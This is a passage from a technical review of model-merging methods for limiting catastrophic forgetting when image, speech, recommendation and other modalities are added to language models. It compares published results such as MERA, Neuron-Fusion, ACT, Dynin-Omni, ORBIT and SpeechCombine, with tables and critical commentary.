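Zhu, Zhang and colleagues then trained the weighted merge further on mathematical text, image questions and video in a 3:2:1 mixture. Scores on the knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro rose slightly in the first 100 steps and fell after about 1,000, while MMMU scores generally improved. Further training therefore brought back the trade-off that merging had eased. The researchers tracked text ability only with MMLU and MMLU-Pro, so it's unclear how this training affected reasoning and instruction following, which image training had damaged most.

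### Merging, then retraining only the connectors

Training after a merge can't damage text performance if the language model stays frozen. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) freeze it for this training in *Merge then Realign*, where their method, MERA, adds modalities one after another. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to handle images, video, audio and point clouds (3D shapes stored as sets of points), in that order and in reverse.

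MERA has no score for individual weights. It merges only the language model and keeps every encoder and connector as trained. After the i-th modality, the rule is

merged = ((i − 1) / i) × previous model + (1 / i) × newly trained model,

so α is 0.5 for the second modality and 0.25 for the fourth. For the first modality α is 1, which means that the original Llama 3 never enters the average. The method protects earlier modalities but not the original text abilities, and Zhang and colleagues ran no text-only tests. Counting the text model as a stage would make α = 0.5 for the first modality.

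Merging also creates a mismatch between the connectors and the language model, because each connector learned to produce vectors for a version of the model that the merge replaces. Zhang and colleagues call this *misalignment*. To repair it, they freeze the encoders and the language model and train all the connectors on a random 1% or 10% of the data from every modality so far.

Scores for old modalities are percentages of what a model trained on that modality alone achieves. With 10% of the data, MERA reached 99.84% after all four modalities, averaged over both orders, while the best competing method reached 79.47%. The next table gives averages over the training stages. "Penalty" stands for elastic weight consolidation, which discourages training from moving weights that matter for earlier tasks.

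| Method | Images first | Point clouds first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.8 | 49.0 |
| Ordinary training, then realigning | 87.9 | 71.9 |
| Merging only | 90.3 | 70.0 |
| Penalty only | 74.9 | 68.0 |
| Penalty, then realigning | 94.5 | 91.0 |
| Merging, then realigning (MERA) | 101.0 | 93.4 |

Realigning the connectors after ordinary training did about as well as merging alone. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a mismatch between the connectors and the language model, which a little connector training could fix. When the penalty method got the same realignment, MERA's lead over it shrank to 6.5 points in one order and 2.4 in the other. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller gap could be noise.

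A short realignment might also help a model like Aya Vision, whose connector was never trained with the merged language model. It would add little compute, because MERA with 1% of the data took 54 GPU-hours for all four modalities, compared with 53 for ordinary training.

### Selection against a tuned single ratio

To show that selection helps, an experiment has to tune the single ratio as carefully as the selective method. For image models, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) come closest to this in *Locate-then-Merge*. They merged LLaVA-NeXT versions of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion) with the original chat models and varied the share of changes kept for several merging methods.

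Their method, Neuron-Fusion, scores whole neurons by adding up the absolute changes of all the weights that belong to a neuron. A small number of neurons changed far more than the rest. Yu and Ananiadou assume that these neurons hold the new visual abilities and that many small changes elsewhere cause the forgetting. The method has three steps:

1. Mark the neurons with the highest scores.
2. Weaken the changes throughout the network, either with a single ratio or by dropping the smaller changes, as TIES does.
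3. Put the marked neurons' changes back, either by restoring them in full or by enlarging whatever survived the second step.

The method uses no training data, but choosing its settings requires test questions. In the table, the text score is the average of seven tests, and the image score is the average of six. The base model's image scores come from combining it with the image-trained model's encoder and connector.

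| Model | Llama 3: text | Llama 3: images | Llama 3: overall | Mistral: text | Mistral: images | Mistral: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62.91 | 48.63 | 55.77 | 56.89 | 32.53 | 44.71 |
| Image-trained model | 57.14 | 64.76 | 60.95 | 55.40 | 63.07 | 59.23 |
| Single ratio | 61.39 | 63.90 | 62.65 | 56.86 | 63.16 | 60.01 |
| TIES | 62.43 | 62.19 | 62.31 | 57.60 | 62.57 | 60.08 |
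| Single ratio, neurons restored | 61.89 | 63.90 | 62.90 | 57.80 | 62.73 | 60.27 |
| TIES, neurons restored | 61.80 | 63.27 | 62.54 | 57.34 | 62.43 | 59.89 |

The best neuron method beat the single ratio by 0.25 points on Llama 3 and 0.26 on Mistral. All the individual test scores are multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions per test. If so, the method answered 17 more of the 3,500 text questions correctly on Llama 3 and did equally well on images. On Mistral it answered 33 more text questions correctly but 13 fewer image questions. Yu and Ananiadou say Neuron-Fusion consistently outperforms other merging methods, but only two of its five versions beat the single ratio on either model.

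On Llama 3, restoring the most-changed neurons improved text, which is also odd. Restoring them makes the merged model more like the image-trained one, so it should help images at the expense of text. The version with restored neurons probably started from a lower ratio, which may explain some of its advantage.

Yu and Ananiadou report a large recovery on ScienceQA, a set of school-science questions. Mistral scored 0% with its original weights, 7% after the second step and 52.6% after the third. Many of the early wrong answers were refusals, such as saying that the model couldn't see the image. But TIES alone reached 53.8%, so on this test the third step mostly restored abilities that the second had weakened too much. Unlike the NeuPAT training experiments, these experiments have no control that restores an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

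The strongest case for merging only some of the weights comes from text-only models whose weights had moved far apart. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore science skills in nine languages to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, by transferring them from the general chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

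Their method, ACT, uses data from the lost ability to decide what to restore. It runs 1,500 examples per language and subject through both models and compares every *channel*, a single output number that one row of a weight matrix produces. A channel's score is the average absolute difference between the two models over the answer tokens. ACT takes the top 1% for each ability and moves only those rows towards the general model:

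merged row = mathematics row + λ × (general row − mathematics row).

With λ = 0.4, this changed 4.73% of the weights. A light round of fine-tuning on mathematics and science can follow.

| Method | Mathematics, English and Chinese (%) | Science, nine other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Single ratio | 87.6 | 13.4 |
| ACT | 87.4 | 16.0 |
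| Fine-tuning only | 81.2 | 16.7 |
| Single ratio, then fine-tuning | 84.0 | 17.1 |
| ACT, then fine-tuning | 85.0 | 19.2 |

The channels that ACT chose were mostly not the ones whose weights had changed most. For mathematics and science in English and Arabic, ACT's top 1% of channels and the top 1% by weight change had only 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels in common, though the overlap reached about 20% for some languages, such as Hungarian. This is evidence against ranking neurons by the size of their changes, as Neuron-Fusion does. *Model-Dowser* (2026) also scores weights by their importance to a model's existing abilities, without using any data, but it applies the scores during fine-tuning instead of merging.

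Jin, Zhou and colleagues compared ACT with a single merging ratio over a range of λ, and ACT recovered more science ability at every value. The single ratio failed to reach the general model's level even at high λ, where the merge should closely resemble that model. This suggests a ridge of high loss between the two models. The team attributes the failure partly to Alibaba's further pre-training on a large amount of mathematical text, which had moved the weights a long way. That fits Song and Zheng's squared-distance limit.

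However, the science scores are a poor measure of recovery because they come from GPQA, where the general model did no better than chance and ACT's best result was below chance. ACT may have restored the tendency to give readable answers in Bengali or Telugu more than any knowledge of science.

ACT's advantage over a single ratio nearly vanished when the models were closer together. Jin, Zhou and colleagues also merged three versions of Llama 2 specialised for mathematics, science and code, which had changed much less from their common base. ACT averaged 41.8 and the single ratio 41.6. ACT's reported setting kept the top 90% of channels for each ability, so it selected very little. An image-trained model and its own base are usually closer to this case, so a developer can expect most of the benefit from tuning one ratio. Selection is worth trying when a test of several ratios shows a ridge.

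## Merging when the adapted model has new tokens

When a modality is added through new tokens, the adapted model has embedding rows for those tokens that the base model lacks, so a plain average of the two models is undefined.

### Rows without a counterpart

Kim and colleagues built Dynin-Omni from MMaDA, a masked-diffusion model with 8 billion weights that reads and produces text and images. They added 4,096 speech rows to each matrix, and the merging formula has no base values for those rows.

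Filling the missing rows with zeros would make the formula computable, but at α = 0.4 it would shrink every speech row to 40% of its length, and its logit for a given hidden state by the same factor. If the right speech token had a logit of 10 and the best text token had 8, the merge would lower the speech token's logit to 4, and the model would write text where it should produce speech. Filling the missing rows with the new rows' starting values instead would mix what those rows learned with values that contain no knowledge of speech.

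The new rows therefore have to come from the adapted model unchanged. The old token rows exist in both models, and Kim and colleagues compared three rules for them:

- *Shared Merging* averages the old rows with the same α as the shared weights.
- *Stage 1-Only Merging* takes the old rows from the adapted model.
- *Modality-disentangled merging* takes the old rows from the base model.

All three rules average the shared weights.

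### What speech and video training did to MMaDA

Stage 1 trained MMaDA to recognise speech, synthesise speech and caption videos. It used about 14,000 hours of speech and 10.7 million captioned videos, with no text replay. Stage 2 merged the resulting model with the original MMaDA, then trained the merged model on text, images, video and speech together. Stage 3 continued training on harder material, including worked reasoning.

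The table shows the scores at the end of each stage. MME-P is a set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, scored out of 2,000. GenEval measures, from 0 to 1, how well generated pictures match their prompts.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | MME-P | GenEval | Speech recognition, word errors (%) | Speech synthesis, word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3 | 1410.7 | 0.63 | – | – |
| After Stage 1 | 4.2 | 413.8 | 0.12 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
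| After Stage 2 | 64.1 | 1576.5 | 0.63 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| After Stage 3 | 83.7 | 1672.9 | 0.87 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Stage 1 destroyed most of the measured abilities in text and images. On POPE the model scored 30.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably no longer gave readable answers to many questions.

Stage 2 restored the old abilities, but it combined a merge with 34,560 GPU-hours of training, more than half of the project's compute. The training data included 1.6 million text examples, some from mathematics collections. The stage scores alone can't show how much of the recovery came from merging.

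### What the merge did and what training did

Kim and colleagues also tested the models immediately after merging, and again after 10,000 updates of Stage 2 training. One comparison run skipped the merge but used the same data, optimizer and number of updates.

| Model | Further updates | GSM8K (%) | POPE (%) | Speech recognition, word errors (%) | Speech synthesis, word errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
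| Not merged | 0 | 4.2 | 30.7 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| α = 0.4, old rows averaged | 0 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 120.0 | 150.0 |
| α = 0.4, old rows from adapted model | 0 | 28.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 | 120.0 |
| α = 0.4, old rows from base model | 0 | 23.4 | 72.1 | 69.7 | 81.4 |
| Not merged | 10,000 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 10.5 | 20.0 |
| α = 0.6, old rows from base model | 10,000 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| α = 0.4, old rows from base model | 10,000 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 6.46 | 10.22 |

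With the old rows taken from the base model, merging raised GSM8K from 4.2% to 23.4% before any further training. The next 10,000 updates added 14.6 points to the merged model and 13.8 points to the unmerged one. Almost all of the merged model's 20-point lead at the end therefore came from the merge itself.

But merging raised the speech recognition error rate from 12.5% to 69.7%, which makes the model useless for transcription. Aya Vision lost much less of its image ability at the same merging ratio. Kim and colleagues score models by the harmonic mean of the share of old abilities kept and the share of new abilities kept. Right after merging, the score was 39.3, against 38.9 for the unmerged model, so the gains on text and images barely outweighed the loss on speech.

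Further training then quickly restored the merged model's speech ability. It started 57 points behind the unmerged model on speech recognition and finished 4 points ahead. One likely reason is that transcription also needs language ability, which the merge had partly restored. The unmerged model had to relearn text and images while it improved at speech.

The controlled test covers only the first 10,000 updates of Stage 2. At 128 examples per update, that is 1.28 million examples out of more than 30 million. After the test, the GSM8K score rose another 26 points by the end of Stage 2. Merging accounted for about 19 of the 60 points gained in Stage 2, and training accounted for the other 41. Kim and colleagues did not train an unmerged model to the end of the stage, so the merged model's lead might have shrunk by then.

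Many of the figures for the comparison runs are round numbers, such as 35.0, 70.0 and 120.0, and may be approximate. The gaps after training, 20 points on GSM8K and 26 on POPE, are large enough to remain even if they are.

### Why averaging the old rows does worse

Averaging the old rows gave the best GSM8K score right after the merge. By Kim and colleagues' own formula, it kept about 71% of the old abilities, compared with 64% when the old rows came from the base model, although they write that it retains neither the old nor the new abilities well. It kept less of the speech ability, 16% compared with 28%.

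The rule's effect on later training is clearer in a smaller experiment. Kim and colleagues trained the full 8-billion-weight model on only 256 recordings with transcripts, merged it at α = 0.5 under each rule, and then trained it for 8,192 updates on a mixture of modalities. The last column gives the overlap between the model's GSM8K solutions and the reference solutions.

| Old rows | Speech recognition errors before training (%) | Speech recognition errors after training (%) | Solution overlap after training |
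|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 289.8 | 28.7 | 15.0 |
| From adapted model | 131.9 | 29.3 | 23.0 |
| From base model | 108.1 | 22.1 | 31.2 |

After training, keeping the base model's old rows gave the best result on all six measures in the experiment, which also covered captions, speech synthesis and image generation. The text and image scores come from only 32 examples per task, so the size of each gap is uncertain.

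The quadratic argument, in which the best ratio depends on how sharply each loss curves, explains why the base model's rows work better than the adapted model's. Text depends heavily on the old token rows, while speech training gains little from changing them because the words in a transcript keep their meanings. Much of their movement in Stage 1 may come from the softmax pushing them away from speech positions. The best ratio for these rows should therefore be close to zero.

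This doesn't explain why averaged rows did worse at speech recognition than either model's own rows in both experiments before further training. That pattern suggests that loss is higher between the two models than at either one. Kim and colleagues suggest that averaging disrupts the token representations each model has learned.

The end-of-sequence token may also play a part. Surplus words count as errors, so a model that doesn't stop can score far worse than one that recognizes no speech. Stage 1 left the end-of-sequence token, an old token, out of the training targets, so training pushed its output row away from other tokens' positions and never pulled it towards its own. Taking the old rows from the base model restores a row already trained to end an answer. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the merged models failed to stop, so this is a guess.

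They also tried only three settings for the old rows: the base model's values, the adapted model's values, and a merge with the same α as the shared weights. A small separate ratio for these rows, such as 0.1, might do better.

### Which GSM8K score belongs to the base model

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model surpassed its base model on GSM8K by the end of Stage 2, scoring 64.1% against 56.3%. Elsewhere they list 73.4% for MMaDA, which would reverse that conclusion.

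The two figures probably describe different versions of MMaDA. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained MMaDA in three stages, starting from the text model LLaDA-8B. Its GSM8K score was 17.4% after the first stage, 65.2% after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and 73.4% after reinforcement learning. According to Kim and colleagues' model card, Dynin-Omni started from the version before reinforcement learning, so 73.4% belongs to a later version.

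Estimates for the version they did use still vary widely:

| GSM8K (%) | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 65.2 | Yang and colleagues | Their own test |
| 56.3 | Kim and colleagues | Base model in the comparison of stages |
| 47.6 | Kim and colleagues | Fast decoding, five worked examples in the prompt |
| 48 | *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) | No examples in the prompt |

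The Stage 2 model scores above three of these four figures and just below the highest. It also scores below the finished MMaDA and below LLaDA-8B, which Yang and colleagues list at 70.7%. The claim therefore holds against the version Kim and colleagues measured, but it doesn't show that Stage 2 recovered all of the model family's earlier ability. Only the final Dynin-Omni, at 83.7%, exceeds every figure, but its Stage 3 training included large amounts of new reasoning data.

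The base model's MME-P score of 1410.7 and GenEval score of 0.63 also look misplaced, because they are identical to those that Yang and colleagues published for MMaDA after reinforcement learning. The base model's row seems to combine scores from two versions of the model.

MMaDA had probably forgotten some of its text ability before Dynin-Omni existed, and merging with a base model can restore only abilities that the base model still has. *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* found that MMaDA before reinforcement learning was about 30% less accurate on GSM8K than LLaDA's chat model under the same sampling settings, and gives catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause.

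### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

A masked-diffusion model fills in a preset number of masked positions. During training, the end-of-sequence token also serves as padding, so it fills every position after the answer. If a transcript takes up 12 of 64 positions, the other 52 targets are end tokens. A model that predicts the end token everywhere gets 81% of the positions right without using the recording.

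Yang and colleagues encountered a related problem when generating text. When asked to describe a painting in detail, MMaDA wrote one short sentence if it filled in all 1,024 positions as a single block, but a full paragraph if it worked through blocks of 64 from left to right.

Kim and colleagues dealt with the shortcut by leaving end tokens out of the loss in Stage 1 and including them from Stage 2 on. They tested both settings in each stage, after 10,000 updates. The word errors in the table are for speech recognition, and the last two columns cover recognition and synthesis together.

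| Training | Total errors (%) | Wrong words (%) | Missing words (%) | Surplus words (%) | Stopped too early (%) | Never stopped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, with end tokens | 131.8 | 9.2 | 88.6 | 34.0 | 60 | 5 |
| Stage 1, without end tokens | 100.65 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 77.65 | 3 | 77 |
| Stage 2, without end tokens | 14.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 2 | 68 |
| Stage 2, with end tokens | 6.46 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.46 | 3 | 3 |

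Both Stage 1 models had very high total error rates, but they failed in very different ways. The model trained with end tokens got about 2% of the words in the correct transcripts right, meaning it neither replaced them nor left them out. The model trained without end tokens got 77% right but kept writing after the transcript should have ended, so Stage 2 only had to teach it when to stop.

The delay is modestly better than simpler schedules. In a test with the same 256 recordings and no merging, the recognition error rate was 71.3% with end tokens throughout training and 64.3% with the delay. *Omni-Diffusion* instead weakens the loss on end tokens, and applying that rule in the first stage gave 65.2%. Training on all modalities from the start, with end tokens throughout, gave the highest error rate (80.2%) but the best speech synthesis.

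A model that generates text from left to right predicts the end token once per answer, so padding doesn't train it to predict that token at every position. Delaying the end token is probably most useful for masked-diffusion models.

### ORBIT: merging during training

Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, added tokens for the items in a shop's catalogue. Their model reads the list of products a customer has reviewed on Amazon and predicts the next one. Another network converts each product's description into a vector, and a quantizer turns the vector into four discrete tokens, much as a speech tokenizer does with sound. The researchers appended these tokens to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, mostly the version with 1 billion weights.

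Ordinary fine-tuning cut the average score on eight text benchmarks from 35.7 to 15.5, about the level of guessing, and nearly all of the drop came in the first 2,000 steps. Merging the final model with the original at a range of ratios never produced a model with both good text scores and good recommendations.

Verma and colleagues blame the speed of the forgetting, but the learning rate could be another reason. Fine-tuning used a peak learning rate of 0.02, while the runs that merged during training used a constant 0.001. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors combine less well after training at high learning rates. A single merge might have worked better after fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, but Verma and colleagues don't report that test.

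ORBIT merges repeatedly during training. After each update, it measures the share of weights whose sign differs from the original model's. When the share passes a limit, such as 0.7%, it replaces every weight with the average of its current and original values, and training continues. It excludes the rows for new tokens from both the measurement and the averaging, because their original values were random.

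Averaging once doesn't always restore a weight's sign. If a weight has moved from 0.02 to −0.01, averaging gives 0.005, which is positive again. If it has moved to −0.05, averaging gives −0.015, and it needs a second merge to turn positive. Verma and colleagues prove that a limited number of merges in a row always restores every sign, though their experiments never needed more than one at a time.

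The table compares ORBIT on sports and outdoor products with Soup-to-Go, an earlier method that averages the adapted model with the original at fixed intervals. Recall is the percentage of cases in which the right product was among the model's first ten suggestions.

| Method | 1B model: text | 1B model: recall (%) | 4B model: text | 4B model: recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 | 0 | 57.0 | 0 |
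| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 | 3.76 | 15.6 | 3.63 |
| Soup-to-Go, merging every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.15 | 48.1 | 2.54 |
| ORBIT | 29.0 | 2.58 | 47.9 | 2.58 |

At the 1B size, ORBIT made better recommendations here but scored slightly lower on text. With a limit of 0.7%, it beat Soup-to-Go at this interval on both measures for toys and for beauty products. At the 4B size, the two methods are practically tied. Merging often seems to matter more than using distance to choose when to merge.

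The evidence for counting signs is also incomplete. When Verma and colleagues used ordinary distance between the weights instead, a limit of 50 preserved all the text ability and a third of the recommendation ability, while a limit of 500 preserved almost no text ability. They did not test any limits in between, where the best trade-off probably lies.

### From catalogue items to speech and images

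ORBIT's set-up closely resembles the token route. The new tokens come from a quantizer, their rows start with random values, and merging doesn't change them. As with Dynin-Omni, a single merge after heavy forgetting didn't produce a model that was good at both the old and the new tasks. Kim and colleagues fixed this by training on both after the merge, which required data for the old tasks, while Verma and colleagues merged many times and needed no old data. Repeated merging would therefore be most attractive to a developer who has no suitable text for replay.

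The experiment provides little evidence about competition in the softmax, because Verma and colleagues gave the item tokens their own softmax and counted the text softmax towards the loss only for a few control tokens. Text ability still collapsed, which is further evidence that changes to the shared weights can cause severe forgetting without any competition between old and new tokens.

Speech and images would probably demand more from the model than recommendations do. A recommendation is four tokens long and refers to something with a written description, while Dynin-Omni produces 25 tokens for every second of speech. ORBIT also kept about 70% of the fine-tuned model's recall, which may be acceptable for product suggestions. A speech recogniser that lost nearly a third of its ability would be hard to use, unless further training could restore the lost ability as quickly as it did in Dynin-Omni.

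## Merging in speech models, animal-sound models and robot controllers

Merging with a single ratio has worked best on image models. Dynin-Omni, which learned speech through new tokens, could barely transcribe after merging and needed a lot more training. Researchers have also tried merging on speech models trained in other ways, a model that identifies animals by their calls, and robot controllers.

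### Replay beat merging in a speech model trained in stages

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, taught speech to the language part of an 11-billion-weight Llama 3.2 chat model. They took the token route, adding 10,000 speech units to the vocabulary, and trained in three stages:

1. Speech recognition, on 960 hours of LibriSpeech recordings.
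2. Speech synthesis, on the same recordings. The model writes each word and then the speech tokens for that word.
3. Spoken question answering, on written conversations that a speech synthesiser had read aloud.

They trained the attention matrices with a rank-64 LoRA, and fully trained the embedding matrix, the output head and the last five attention layers.

Without a countermeasure, the model's accuracy on written Llama Questions fell from 70.0% to 14.3%, and its IFEval score fell from 67.1% to 9.2%. The largest drop came in the synthesis stage, the first in which the model was trained to predict speech tokens. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that image tokens interfere with text when a model has to predict them.

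Hsiao and colleagues compared three remedies:

- *Merging* averaged four saved models, with 90% of the weight on the final one, 5% on the model after synthesis, 3% on the model after recognition and 2% on the original. They also tried the TIES and DARE variants.
- *A reduced LoRA scale* shrank the LoRA correction after training to 94% or 88% of its size.
- *Replay* mixed samples from every earlier stage, and from a set of written conversations, into the current stage. For every 200 examples in the current stage, they drew one from each earlier dataset.

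The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three columns are for Llama Questions, and the LoRA rows use the 88% setting.

| Remedy | Written question | Spoken question, written answer | Spoken question, spoken answer | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0 | – | – | 67.1 |
| None | 14.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Merging | 19.3 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Reduced LoRA scale | 16.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
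| Replay | 66.3 | 50.3 | 28.7 | 47.5 |
| Replay and merging | 68.0 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 50.3 |
| Replay and reduced LoRA scale | 68.7 | 50.7 | 28.7 | 49.0 |

Replay kept by far the most, even though the written conversations made up only about half a percent of each stage. It also raised accuracy on spoken questions from 7.3% to 50.3%. Some of that gain may come from replaying the earlier speech tasks, because the model answers a spoken question by first transcribing it. Even with replay, instruction following fell by about 20 points.

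The conversations were also unusually well suited to limiting forgetting, because a Llama 3 model had generated them and they resembled what the original model would have written. Replaying text from an unrelated source may be less effective.

Combining replay with either merging or a reduced LoRA scale improved written answers slightly. The gain on Llama Questions was about two points, or five to seven questions if the test has 300. Merging reduced the share of correct spoken answers from 28.7% to 16.7%, and by more than half on two other question sets. Reducing the LoRA scale barely lowered spoken accuracy.

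Merging at this strength should have lost almost nothing either, since the parabola predicts that it keeps at least 99% of the gain. One possible reason for the loss is that merging also averages the token rows and the last five attention layers, which reducing the LoRA scale doesn't change. Averaging the old token rows hurt speech in Dynin-Omni too. Hsiao and colleagues didn't test this explanation or say how they merged the 10,000 new rows, which the original model lacks.

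Dash and colleagues found the opposite ranking for Aya Vision, where merging beat replay on images and about matched it on text. The two studies tested very different merges. Dash and colleagues merged at a weight of 0.5 in that test, which should undo about 75% of the damage. Hsiao and colleagues' average keeps 90% to 98% of the final change, depending on how much of that change the earlier stages had already made, so it should undo only 4% to 19% of the damage.

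The speech study shows that replaying a small amount of well-matched data works very well, but it doesn't show that merging at a lower ratio would fail. Still, a lower ratio would probably have damaged speech badly, as it did in Dynin-Omni.

### Merging halfway through speech training

Developers at Alibaba avoid that problem by merging partway through training, so that the model can relearn speech afterwards. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) describes the method, called Core-Cocktail, for voice assistants with 8 and 30 billion weights. It addresses a trade-off in the learning rate, where a high rate teaches speech quickly but damages text ability, and a low rate makes training stall.

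The team first freezes the language model and trains the speech encoder, the connector and a separate head that produces speech tokens. Core-Cocktail then has three steps:

1. Train the language model, encoder and connector with a learning rate that falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵.
2. Average the language model with the original at α = 0.5, following Xiao and colleagues' LM-Cocktail.
3. Train the merged model with a rate that falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

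Dynin-Omni's developers also merged first to restore language, then trained the model to repair speech. The Alibaba team had an easier task because its model's separate speech head handles much of the sound generation. Alibaba's language model processes 5 positions for each second of speech, whereas Dynin-Omni's has to produce 25 tokens.

The finished 8B model scored 78.5% on a spoken version of IFEval, while six other open speech models of similar size scored between 38.0% and 66.5%. Those six use different language models and training data, so it isn't possible to tell from this comparison how much the merge contributed.

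Alibaba still used this recipe in 2026, but in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* Core-Cocktail is only the first of four tuning stages. The second is a form of distillation. The speech model receives a recording and generates its own answer. A text model receives the transcript and the same partial answer and predicts probabilities for each next token, and the speech model is trained towards those probabilities. A frozen copy of the speech model, which receives the original recording, supplies a second set of targets so that training on transcripts doesn't erase what the model has learned from tone of voice and background sound. The team uses merging to get a good starting point and relies on further training to transfer the rest of the text model's ability.

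### Adding a speech change to a chat model

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, keep chat tuning out of speech training, whereas the methods so far let speech training damage a chat model and then repair the damage. Their model, SpeechCombine, uses both the pre-trained Qwen3-8B, which only continues text, and the chat model that Alibaba made from it by instruction tuning.

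Du and colleagues trained the pre-trained version on about 30,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks. They then computed

merged = pre-trained + λ × (speech-trained − pre-trained) + (chat − pre-trained).

The two brackets are task vectors, one for speech and one for following instructions. The pre-trained model plus the whole second bracket is just the chat model, so the formula is the same as

merged = chat + λ × (speech-trained − pre-trained).

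Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pre-trained model, 0.60 in the chat model and 0.40 after speech training. With λ = 0.85, the value Du and colleagues chose, the merged weight is 0.60 + 0.85 × (−0.10) = 0.515. This is the same as an ordinary merge at α = 0.85, except that speech training started from the pre-trained model instead of the chat model.

#### New tokens that carry no words

SpeechCombine adds new tokens, but uses them for less than Dynin-Omni does. A separate recognition system, Whisper, transcribes the speech, and the language model reads the transcript as ordinary text. The tokens after each sentence describe how the speaker said it. They give five numbers for every word, for its typical pitch, pitch range, pitch slope, duration and loudness, and each number takes one of 512 levels. The new vocabulary consists of those 512 levels and a few markers.

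Neither the pre-trained model nor the chat model has rows for the new speech tokens, and Du and colleagues don't explain how their formula treats them. When the merged model reasoned at length before answering, its reasoning could degenerate into meaningless speech tokens, so the researchers mask these tokens whenever the model should be writing text.

A model trained only on audiobooks also stops producing part of its old vocabulary, the markers that end an answer or a stretch of reasoning, because they never occur in audiobooks. Du and colleagues prevented this by inserting the end-of-answer marker after 20% of the text passages in the training data and the end-of-reasoning marker after 2%. Dynin-Omni had the same problem after the first stage of its training.

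#### Text and speech scores

Du and colleagues asked all questions in speech. In the table, "recogniser and chat model" means that Whisper transcribed each question and the original Qwen3-8B chat model answered it, which shows the chat model's text ability before any speech training. The middle column shows results for a model trained from the chat model on the same 30,000 hours, without merging. The first six rows give the percentage of correct answers. The emphasis rows give F1, which is high only if a model picks out most of the emphasised words and few others.

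| Test | Recogniser and chat model | Speech training from the chat model | SpeechCombine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 83.3 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| MMSU (questions on many subjects) | 73.2 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| TruthfulEval | 71.1 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| MLC (reasoning) | 93.3 | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| MLCpro (harder reasoning) | 94.1 | 88.3 | 89.0 |
| Detecting emphasised words | 19.9 | 2.5 | 60.8 |
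| Speaking with requested emphasis | 16.4 | 9.9 | 31.4 |
| Speaking with requested emotion | 5.1 | 24.2 | 45.4 |

SpeechCombine beat the unmerged model on every test. It matched or beat the untouched chat model on three of the six tests and scored 4.6 to 11 points lower on the other three, although Du and colleagues describe it as equal or better on text questions. Its lead on OpenBookQA may come partly from the prompt, because they added an instruction about the answer format to help SpeechCombine meet the strict scoring rules.

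The emphasis result is striking because neither speech training nor instruction tuning included questions about emphasis. However, Du and colleagues had to begin the model's reasoning with "Based on the prosody". Otherwise, it guessed from the sentence's meaning which words were stressed.

Du and colleagues say it is crucial to start speech training from the pre-trained model. The table isn't enough to establish this because, unlike SpeechCombine, the model in the middle column started from the chat model and was not merged afterwards. Merging that model with the original chat model at α = 0.85 would separate the two effects, but they don't report doing this.

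They did vary λ:

| λ | OpenBookQA | Detecting emphasis | Recognising emotion | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89.9 | – | – | – |
| 0.80 | 86.8 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.85 | 86.6 | 60.8 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| 0.90 | – | 64.6 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| 1.00 | – | 60.5 | 29.9 | 43.2 |

Text scores fell slowly as λ rose. According to Du and colleagues, speech scores improve with λ, and below 0.6 the model no longer recognises the speech tokens. In their table, the emphasis score follows this pattern only up to about 0.9, and the emotion recognition score halved between 0.80 and 1.00. One reason may be that only about 100 hours of the training data had emotion labels, while the test score also depends on chat skill, because the model has to give a sensible, sympathetic reply. If so, applying the full speech change lowered the emotion score by weakening chat ability more than it raised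 the score by improving speech understanding.

The recipe also worked on Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, though with much lower scores. Both reached an F1 of about 33 on detecting emphasis, for example. A developer can reuse the idea only if the maker of a chat model has also published the pre-trained version. Because Whisper supplies the words, these results provide little evidence about merging a model that has to learn to understand speech by itself.

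### Instruction following in an animal-sound model

NatureLM-audio answers questions about animal recordings. Its developers took the encoder route, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA for about 2 million steps on sounds paired with text. Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, found that the model had become very rigid. When asked for either the common name or the scientific name of the animal in a recording, it was right 60% to 80% of the time. When asked for both, its accuracy fell to 6% on marine mammals and 12% on birds. It often gave one name and then went on to describe the animal's behaviour.

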